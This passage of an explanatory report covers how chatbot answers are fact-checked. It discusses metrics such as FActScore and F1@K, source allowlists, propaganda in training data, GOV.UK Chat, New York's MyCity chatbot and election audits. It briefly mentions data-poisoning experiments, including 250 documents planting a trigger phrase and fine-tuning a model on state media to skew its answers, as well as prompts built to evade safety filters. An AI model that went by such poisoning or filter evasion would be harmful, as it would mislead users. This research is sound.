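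The check can also miss errors at the first step, when a model extracts the claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used this procedure on the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Two people reviewed the claims that a model had extracted from 100 summaries. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, half of them because they didn't make sense on their own, but the model had missed another 273 factual claims, about one in six. The later steps could not catch any errors in those.

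### Scoring an answer

The simplest measure is the share of claims that the evidence supports, which Min and colleagues named FActScore. For an answer *y*,

f(y) = supported claims in y / all claims in y.

The chatbot's original answer scores 2/5, or 40 percent, and the revised one scores 3/3, or 100 percent. A model's FActScore is its average score over many answers, excluding questions it declined to answer. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58 percent on biographies and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 72 percent. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure.

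A FActScore depends on the source used for checking, which was Wikipedia in these tests. It also relies on three assumptions: the source doesn't contradict itself, nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and all claims matter equally. The last assumption fails in the Minnesota example. The wrong witness rule could stop someone from voting, while bad advice about queues would delay them by a few minutes, yet each counts as one claim.

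A model can also raise its FActScore by saying less. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks claims through Google searches, along with a score that also rewards coverage. *HalluLens* (2025) describes this score, F1@K, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with recall based on the length people prefer. If an answer has *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims, then

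P = S/(S + N), R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

where *K* is the number of supported facts that a reader is assumed to want. With *K* = 64, an answer with 20 supported claims and no errors scores 0.48. An answer with 60 supported claims and 6 errors scores 0.92. In the results that *HalluLens* quotes, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8 percent, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 95.0.

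F1@K rewards supported facts whether or not the reader needs them. *FactAlign* (2024), which follows SAFE's procedure, adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to every prompt. An answer with 64 facts would be a poor one for someone who wants a registration deadline. It is better to check answers against a full list of what they should contain, as *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) did for several models. Counting coverage changed which models ranked best in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Most models also covered less outside English, and DeepSeek's coverage fell from 76 percent in English to 50 percent in Portuguese. Such lists rarely exist for open questions, but an election office could write one for each of its common questions.

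Other tests judge the whole answer at once. In FACTS Grounding, a model must answer from a supplied text of up to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and three AI judges assess whether the answer stays within that text. The current version has 860 items, according to *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a newer model. When Google DeepMind (2025) published results for the wider FACTS suite in December 2025, none of the 15 models reached 70 percent overall. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8 percent (*The FACTS Leaderboard*), but on the grounding test it scored 69.0 percent, below the 74.2 percent of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are now a year old, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

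### Why many warnings are false alarms

Suppose one or more answers contain 100 claims, 10 of which are false, and a checker judges both true and false claims correctly 90 percent of the time. It catches 9 of the 10 false claims but also flags 9 of the 90 true ones, so only half of its 18 warnings are right.

In general, the share of warnings that are right is

f·c / (f·c + (1 − f)·a),

where *f* is the share of claims that are false, *c* the share of false claims that the checker catches, and *a* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The same checker looks much better or worse depending on how many errors there are to find:

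| False claims per 1,000 | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

As models improve, a growing share of the warnings from a checker of fixed quality will be false alarms. When 10 percent of claims are false, the checker can flag no more than about 1 percent of true claims for nine in ten of its warnings to be right.

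Deleting everything the checker flags would still make the answers more accurate. In the example with 100 claims, 82 would remain, one of them false, so the error rate would fall from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. But the deletions would include 9 true claims, and one of those might be an exception that the reader needs. It is usually better to search again or have a person review the flagged claims.

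Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, had GPT-5.4 check medical answers in which clinicians had already marked the errors. On a balanced sample, 56 percent of the model's warnings were right, but its other scores imply that only about 6 percent were right on the full collection, where errors were much rarer.

### How well models check facts

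Few of the checkers in recent tests come close to 90 percent accuracy on false claims. The largest multilingual test, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), gave five older models 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The models relied on memory alone. GPT-4o did best, and 73 percent of its verdicts were right, but it gave no verdict on 43 percent of the claims, so it judged only about 42 percent of all the claims correctly.

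All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims worded as opinions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 65 percent on claims stated as facts and 79 percent on those worded as opinions. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models relied on tone and plausibility, which are weaker clues when a factual claim is plainly worded. GPT-4o was also more accurate on claims published after its training data ended than on earlier ones, which is hard to explain by memory of the training data. But OpenAI may have updated the model later, and some of the newer claims may concern older events.

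Accuracy varied between languages too. GPT-3.5 misjudged about half of the Serbian claims and 46 percent of the Arabic ones, compared with 17 percent in German and 12.5 percent in Dutch. A provider that tests its checker only in English could easily overestimate how well it protects people who use other languages.

Newer checkers can search, but they still accept many unsupported claims. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several on two benchmarks. The table shows the share of unsupported claims that each checker accepted as supported.

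| Checker | Searches per answer | Wrongly passed, VeriFastScore benchmark | Wrongly passed, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, from memory | 0 | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from memory | 0 | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 42% | 36% |

SAFE made the most searches but was among the worst at catching unsupported claims, so searching more does not guarantee a better check. EAVer, Zheng and colleagues' own system, groups related claims, searches only when its confidence about a group is low, and reuses the results. Its training data came from the same source as the first benchmark, so the second is the fairer test. On the second, it missed more than a third of the unsupported claims, so a checker like this would catch about 6 out of 10 false claims.

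Medical answers are even harder to check. In the balanced sample that Huang and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 found evidence against only 26 percent of the errors that clinicians had marked. Counting claims with no evidence or conflicting evidence as errors too raised this to 56 percent, but lowered the share of correct warnings to 47 percent. How to treat these undecided claims is therefore an important choice for anyone who runs a checker.

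GPT-5.4 caught the same share of errors when it used about eight times as much reasoning, and fewer when it used Google searches instead of a medical collection. Checking is difficult partly because evidence often doesn't match a claim directly. For example, an answer may give an adult dose of ibuprofen in milligrams, while the source gives it per kilogram of body weight. The checker then has to convert the units and assume a weight.

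Checkers can do much better in a narrow field with orderly records. *VeriFin* (2026) tested a checker on financial claims by six models. Among the answers whose correctness could be assessed, it accepted no wrong ones. But in some tests it accepted only ten correct answers, so it kept out wrong answers partly by rejecting correct ones too.

*Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source checker meant for the public. A user submits a claim and receives an explanation, a list of sources and a reliability score from 0 to 100 percent. Above 60 percent, the system may recommend sharing the claim. Curtis and colleagues describe the design but give no accuracy results, so it is unclear whether claims scored at 80 percent are true about 80 percent of the time.

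### True claims and supported claims

Tests of citations measure whether readers could confirm an answer from its sources. This is useful to know, but it doesn't establish whether the answer is true. An outdated county page, for instance, would support the chatbot's false claim about absentee witnesses, and a claim can be true even if the page cited for it doesn't cover the subject.

Xu and colleagues ran the largest such test on Google's AI Overviews. They entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 Overviews, and compared 98,020 claims with the cited pages. The pages supported 89 percent of the claims, and the other 11 percent lacked proper support. The pages didn't contain 7.0 percent of all claims, contradicted 2.7 percent, and conflicted with one another on 1.4 percent. One Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but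 according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Most Overviews contain about a dozen claims, so 58 percent of Overviews had at least one without proper support.

The true figure may be lower because the researchers couldn't read cited social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5 percent. The researchers' checker seems reliable, since its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

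Two other studies of AI Overviews found much weaker support:

| Study | Questions | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | 89% |
| Webb | Difficult factual questions with short answers | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | about 57% |

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used 3,611 health questions in September. Their checker found support for only 47 percent of the cited statements. They raised the estimate to 57 percent, with a plausible range of 45 to 69 percent, after comparing a sample of the checker's verdicts with human ones. In one example, an Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised. Of all statements, cited or not, 21 percent were factual claims with no citation. The questions were longer and more complex than those in the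 Washington University study by Xu and colleagues, and the checker was stricter. Health as a subject doesn't explain the low figure, because it was the best-supported topic in the Washington University study, at 95 percent.

Oumi, a company that builds checking models, did the third study at the request of the *New York Times*. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the Overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported. Oumi compared claims only with the passages Google had linked to, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full pages. Google objected that the questions didn't resemble real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

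Accuracy can rise while support falls. Oumi compared Overviews for the same 158 questions before and after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent.

Agnoli and colleagues likewise found no relationship between how well an Overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be because the model writes mainly from what it learned in training and then searches for pages that fit. Similarly, Min and colleagues found in 2023 that 36 percent of Perplexity's supported sentences had citations, as did 38 percent of its unsupported ones. Readers therefore can't take a citation as a sign that a claim is true.

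### What the checks miss

Checking the claims in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer left out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that was accurate but never explained how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. In the health study, 89 percent of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for missing content, and 11 percent were for stated errors. The criteria were designed for somewhat longer answers, which may have exaggerated the gap. Still, removing false claims alone could have recovered few of the lost points.

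True claims can also mislead when combined. For example, a Minnesotan might read that voters must be registered and that the online deadline has passed, and wrongly conclude that it is too late to register. A checker could catch this by writing down the conclusion a reader is likely to draw and checking it as an extra claim. But it would have to guess what readers infer, and would sometimes guess wrong.

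Very recent events cause a different problem, because there may not yet be evidence for either an accurate report from an hour ago or an invented one. Sources also change after the model has used them. In the Washington University study, only 48 percent of claims in the climate category appeared to have support, mainly because weather pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. School closures caused similar false alarms. Checking fast-changing facts requires a copy of the evidence from when the model answered.

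A checker may also share the model's errors. The base-rate example assumed that the checker would catch 9 of 10 false claims wherever they came from. Suppose instead that 5 of the 10 come from an outdated page that the checker also relies on. It will pass all 5, and even if it catches 90 percent of the others, it will find only 4 or 5 errors. Using a second company's model doesn't solve this if both models rely on the same page. Checking against a current official source would help more.

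### Cost and delay

Checking an answer usually costs more than writing it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write misleading articles and an AI agent check them with web searches. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.9 cents to check. Checking cost 3.6 times as much as writing for the most expensive writer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 169 times as much for the cheapest, Grok 4.1 Fast. The benchmark measures how much work such articles would create for fact-checkers, so it doesn't show how often the agent's verdicts were right.

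Checking 100,000 answers a day at 17.9 cents each would cost about $17,900 a day, although many chatbot answers are shorter than these articles. Searches made up about two thirds of the cost, so running fewer of them can reduce it substantially. At the 2.5 cents per search that *VEX-Bench* assumes, SAFE's 107 searches per answer would cost about $2.67, and EAVer's 3 would cost about 8 cents. Human checking is more expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography in 2023.

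The searches also take time, so a chatbot that finishes them before answering makes every user wait. If it shows the answer first and corrects it later, some users will already have left or acted on it. An operator can avoid part of this delay by checking standard answers to common questions in advance and repeating the check whenever a source changes. For other questions, it could limit live checks to the claims most likely to cause harm if wrong, such as deadlines, doses and eligibility rules.

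## Restricting a model to approved sources

An operator can control which pages a model retrieves instead of checking its answers afterwards. Checking takes time and money, and it fails if it relies on the same bad page as the model. A blocklist excludes known bad sites, while an allowlist admits only approved ones. The operator of a chatbot for American voters, for example, could limit its searches to state election office websites. The chatbot would then never retrieve a rumour from a partisan site, but it might still find an old official PDF with Minnesota's previous rule on absentee witnesses.

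Neither kind of list removes what the model learned in training, so developers have to filter the training data separately, before training starts.

### Topics with few reliable pages

A search on whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine returns plenty of news reports that answer the question. But a search on whether a Russian missile killed NATO generals in the city of Sumy returns mainly the sites that spread the story, because journalists rarely report that something didn't happen. Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a data void.

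*How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) explains that data voids affect both training data and live searches. Propagandists can appear to be the authorities on an obscure subject by building respectable-looking sites about it. They can also publish large amounts of text about a breaking story before reporters have established the facts. Conspiracy theories can fill a data void without any organised effort. The paper suggests treating a subject as suspect if most of the sites discussing it are little known.

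### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, suspected the network was writing more for chatbots than for people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses.

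In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of prompts and had relied on obscure ones designed to evade safety filters. They also thought it had confused answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to each of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four cited Pravda sites, but only 4 of those used them to support the claim.

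All 34 links to the Pravda network came from the ten narrower questions, where they appeared in about 11 percent of responses. The three general questions, such as the one about NATO forces, produced none in 96 responses. If the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, its links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions about the war. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else.

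Their figures also show the limits of a blocklist. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 responses with Pravda links, Grok gave the other 6, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Blocking the Pravda network would have improved Copilot's sources but removed no links from the answers of Gemini, which gave about 14 of the 21 false answers.

The study was small, and Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out that someone targets data voids deliberately. They doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject.

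Propaganda can also reach a model through its training data. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). A single monthly release of the archive has roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up about one page in 50,000. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, still expects them to skew answers on subjects that matter to Russia. It cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. But that experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is simpler than getting them to repeat as true a story that other pages contradict.

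DFRLab also gave an older open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the first sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The same method failed for a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Propaganda can therefore end up in a model's weights, but being in the archive doesn't guarantee it. DFRLab couldn't test this properly for Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

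A larger, automated audit supports the more reassuring view. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) report that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, particularly when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's account, they questioned it more than half the time.

A shortage of reliable sources therefore seems to explain most of the Pravda citations, at least in English. Blocking the network is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and the sites have no original reporting. But blocking can't fill the gap where no reliable page exists. If a chatbot finds nothing trustworthy after the block, it needs to decline to answer instead of guessing.

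### Chinese state media in searches and training data

The supply of reliable pages also depends on the language. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard audit that tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China. When asked neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. These figures exclude NewsGuard's malicious prompts, so they are closer to ordinary use than the figures from its regular monitor.

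When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence that they had. When asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Mistral told NewsGuard that the chatbot relies on vetted websites and that the company blacklists untrustworthy ones. Either the blacklist didn't cover Xinhua or it didn't work in this case. Mistral acknowledged that reliability varies between languages and said it was working with public institutions to improve its coverage.

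The subject made an even larger difference than the language:

| False claims about | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

Lin and Blachez suggest that international media seldom cover Taiwan's local news, which leaves the subject to Chinese state media. This only partly fits the data-void explanation, because Taiwan has a free press that publishes in Mandarin. Reliable pages may exist but rank low in the chatbots' searches.

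The language gap is about 20 of the 220 responses in each language, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. NewsGuard also lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0 among the versions it tested, and both were well out of date by July 2026. Euronews (2026) reports a similar language effect from a small study by the Policy Genome project, which asked Western, Russian and Chinese models seven questions about Russian propaganda claims.

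Limiting a model's searches can't remove a bias it acquired in training. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of training data, for text from Chinese state-coordinated media (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the rate in Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

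To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B, an open model, further on it. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were, nearly 80 percent of the time, more favourable to the government than the original model's. This is the strongest part of the study because it compares the same model with and without the extra training.

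Waight and colleagues couldn't do this with commercial models, so they compared answers to the same questions in two languages. In a blinded evaluation, nine people rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China than the English one in 75 percent of cases. Across 37 countries, those with less press freedom also tended to get more favourable answers about their governments in the local language. These results are correlations, and other differences between languages could contribute.

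A favourable answer can mislead through selection and wording even when it is true, and an allowlist for searches would not change a model's habits of selecting and wording information. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the developers of TildeOpen, an open model for European languages, therefore removed suspect sites from their training data, including the Pravda network and others under EU sanctions. They also filtered Russian-language text on certain topics because Russian law suppresses other views on them.

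### How GOV.UK Chat works

GOV.UK Chat answers only from guidance published on GOV.UK, the British government's website. The Government Digital Service built the first prototype in July 2023 with an OpenAI model, and the system now runs on Anthropic's Claude models. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes the stages a question passes through. One user who had lost a provisional driving licence asked how to renew it.

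Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. The system uses metadata (information about each page) to favour authoritative and current guidance. It excludes pages that contain personal information. It then splits each page into sections and keeps the headings attached, because a paragraph about fees is of little use without the heading that shows which licence they apply to.

A first guardrail blocks inappropriate questions. A language model also sorts messages by intent, a step called question routing, and chooses a suitable way to respond. For instance, it separates greetings and requests for personal advice from questions that GOV.UK guidance can answer. If a question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it.

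The system then searches the guidance by meaning for the licence question. Another model converts the question and each section of guidance into separate lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search can therefore find a page about replacing a lost licence even though the user wrote "renew".

The system then re-ranks the results. Staff reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave the types different weights. If, for example, the system multiplied similarity by weight, an old press release with a similarity of 0.82 and a weight of 0.6 would score 0.49, while a current guide with a similarity of 0.78 and a weight of 1 would score 0.78.

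Claude receives the best sections and is told to answer only from them and cite the pages. If the sections cover only part of the question, Claude answers that part and directs the user to the most relevant guidance. A second guardrail checks the response before the user sees it.

The team judges changes to the system by six criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer follows the retrieved pages strictly |
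| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
| Reputational safety | The system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate text |

An answer can be grounded but inaccurate if the search finds a page with last year's rates and misses the current one. The completeness criterion covers omissions, which a claim-by-claim check overlooks. But GOV.UK is the only standard of fact, so an answer that repeats an error from an official page can meet every criterion.

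### What the pilots measured

Early results were mixed. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reported that answers weren't accurate enough for a government site and that the system hallucinated in a few cases, mostly when questions were ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports an accuracy of 90 percent, up from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark, and attributes the improvement to both the service's data scientists and better underlying models. The chatbot answered 88 percent of in-scope questions and took 10.7 seconds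 on average. None of the 508 attempts to trick it into harmful or inappropriate answers succeeded.

Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the 10 percent that failed were correct but incomplete, so the chatbot said something false in fewer than 10 percent of its answers.

For a user, the two percentages have to go together. Assume that the 90 percent applies to the questions the chatbot answered, and that both figures describe the same mix of questions. Then out of 100 in-scope questions,

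0.88 × 0.90 × 100 ≈ 79

get an accurate answer, about 9 get an answer that falls short, and 12 get no answer. The 90 percent can't be the share of all in-scope questions that got an accurate answer, because only 88 percent got any answer.

People in the app pilot asked roughly four questions each. If all four are in scope and errors are independent, the chance of at least one substandard answer is 1 − 0.912⁴, or about 31 percent. Errors probably cluster around difficult subjects, so some users would get several substandard answers and many would get none.

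We don't know how this compares with what people would have found without the chatbot. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but it gave no figures for those assistants in its account of the pilots. It also didn't directly compare the chatbot with ordinary search in the 2024 experiment.

The service opened to app users on 26 March 2026, before its official launch in May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the launch, and that performance matched the recent pilot. These people were a small share of the app's 563,000 registered users (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), but the service hadn't yet been publicised.

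Later updates cover use and design. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026), from July, mentions "thousands" of users, and Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), from August, explains how the app warns people about mistakes and links each answer to its source. Neither gives a new accuracy figure, which would be useful because people who join a pilot may ask different questions from the general public, and because guidance and models both change.

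### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot also drew on official pages, but its results were much worse. Mayor Eric Adams's administration released it in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found it gave advice that would have led businesses to break the law. It told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

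The city kept the chatbot online. It added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Visitors eventually had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. But a shopkeeper who doesn't know the law can't tell from a warning which answers are wrong.

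In December 2025 the city's auditor found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent responses and couldn't answer basic questions about city services. The audit, the New York City Comptroller's *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025), recommended structured exercises to look for inaccurate answers and proper performance testing of the whole MyCity website. The city's technology office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

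Testing is the best-documented explanation for the difference between the two systems. The restriction to official pages can't explain it, since both systems relied on them. GOV.UK Chat's first version made errors too, but the Government Digital Service tested the system internally, then with a dozen users, then with 1,000 invited users, and measured each new version before the public launch. New York left much of this testing to journalists and the public, and refused to do more when the auditor asked.

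The difference in models probably mattered too. MyCity dates from 2023, when models hallucinated more, while GOV.UK Chat had moved to newer ones by its launch. The questions also differed. Business owners often ask whether something is legal, and the answer may require combining several rules or noticing an exception on another page. GOV.UK Chat doesn't try to give advice.

No one measured the two systems on the same questions, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. Running MyCity's old questions and pages through a current model would show how much of the problem came from the model. If the errors remained, the likelier causes would be the search or the pages.

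### A benchmark for questions about government

CitizenQuery-UK is a benchmark for comparing models on the same questions about government. To build it, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (*The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, 2026) had a language model write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. They used posts from online forums such as Reddit to make the questions sound natural, and varied the age, education, income and region of the imagined person asking.

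The 11 models tested ranged from open ones such as Llama to ChatGPT 5.2, and none were given the GOV.UK pages. A program splits each response into claims and compares them with the expected answer. The score is F1@K, the earlier measure of precision and coverage, with *K* set to the number of facts in the expected answer.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score, 0.87, and Kimi K2 the lowest, 0.75. The averages don't show how uneven the answers were. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because a typical answer was nearly perfect and a minority were very poor. The average would be about the same if 85 percent of its answers scored 0.96 and the rest scored zero, though the real scores are more varied.

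The Open Data Institute, which led the work, gives examples of poor answers. Llama 3.1 8B said that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could claim the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. Such answers can cost people money or deter them from applying for something they are entitled to.

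No model abstained on more than 1.6 percent of the questions, even though the test also counted responses that corrected a mistaken premise without answering. GOV.UK Chat left 12 percent of in-scope questions unanswered. The two sets of questions differ, but an allowlist gives a chatbot an obvious reason to decline to answer when the approved pages don't contain the information.

The benchmark's scores may be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per response than the expected answer contained. If an expected answer has 12 facts, a response with 29 claims needs about 22 of them to count as supported to score 0.87. Twelve facts could hardly support 22 claims unless some claims repeat or subdivide the same facts. The small model that judged the claims may therefore have accepted some that weren't in the expected answer, although Majithia and colleagues found only minor disagreement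 when people checked a sample of 100 outputs.

The Open Data Institute also reports that models became less accurate when researchers pushed them to be more concise by showing them three example answers. The detailed results are less clear, because average scores fell for six of the 11 models and rose for the other five.

These scores aren't comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 90 percent, which is the share of whole answers that met every standard. A more useful test would measure how much accuracy the approved sources add by giving the same Claude model the same questions with and without GOV.UK's search system.

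### Who approves the sources

Civil servants choose the sources for GOV.UK Chat. Government departments write the guidance, and staff at the Government Digital Service filter the pages and set the weights for different types of document. Thousands of users tested answers in the pilots but didn't choose the sources. Leaving the choice to civil servants is reasonable for a question about a lost licence, because the government makes the rules and is the best authority on them.

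The same arrangement gives a government considerable power over what its chatbot tells people, because if it controls both the chatbot and the approved pages, it can change the answers by editing the pages. Washenko (2026) reports in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* that the United States launched an official chatbot, America.gov, in September 2026, and that the administration wants it to become the main portal for federal services. Xinhua is also an official source, and a Chinese chatbot that followed it faithfully would score well on groundedness while repeating the false story about the petition.

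Companies usually compile their own lists or buy them. Mistral chooses which websites to vet and blacklist. NewsGuard offers developers a continuously updated feed of Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation sites, according to CEPA's *Russian Propaganda Infects AI Chatbots*. A specialist can respond to new sites faster than most developers, but outsiders can't easily check a private list or learn why a site is on it. TildeOpen's use of EU sanctions is more transparent, because the EU publishes its sanctions and those affected can challenge them in court. But sanctions cover only a few of the sites that publish falsehoods, and governments impose them for political as well as factual reasons.

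Even if the public sets the criteria for a list of approved sources, the operator has to apply them. Publishing the list and any changes to it would let outsiders notice if the operator dropped a newspaper for criticising it. Site owners would also need a way to appeal against the operator's decisions.

A model may need different lists of approved sources for different questions. The official page is enough for someone who asks when a benefit payment is due. But someone who asks whether a cut to that benefit increased child poverty also needs work by independent researchers and the government's critics, because the department that made the cut has an interest in the answer.

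## What tests of live chatbots have found

The Government Digital Service could test GOV.UK Chat internally. Outsiders studying how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers the public have to run an audit, in which they ask several chatbots the same questions and score the answers against facts established beforehand. In 2026, audits of answers about American elections reported failure rates from 0 to 90 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure.

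### How researchers build an audit

NewsGuard tests how chatbots respond to false claims already in circulation. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) took the questions for *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* from the searches Google suggests as people type, and kept their exact wording. Questions like these are closer to ordinary use than NewsGuard's, and fewer of them contain a false premise.

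The wording of a question can affect what a chatbot leaves out, even when the subject stays the same. Utah's mail ballots have a field for four digits that identify the voter, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. An audit that asked only narrow questions would have missed most of these omissions.

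Answers also vary from one run to the next, so an audit that asks each question once records only one of the possible answers. Most audits use new accounts with no history, but Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that answers can depend on the user. The researchers in that report thought it was too early to draw definite conclusions about accuracy.

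Companies often object to audits that reach a model through its developer interface, which may lack the app's system prompt and filters. In AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*, Meta replied that one of them, Llama 2, was a model for developers, not the tool voters would use.

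A test's result can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots by the evaluation company Forum AI. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90 percent failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". More than half of the answers therefore seem to have failed only because of bias or source selection.

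The last choice is the denominator, the set of responses that the failures are a share of. For *The Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. In 48 percent of cases the chatbot didn't say which congressional district the address was in. Of the guides that did name a district, 22 percent named the wrong one. The share of all guides that named a wrong district is therefore

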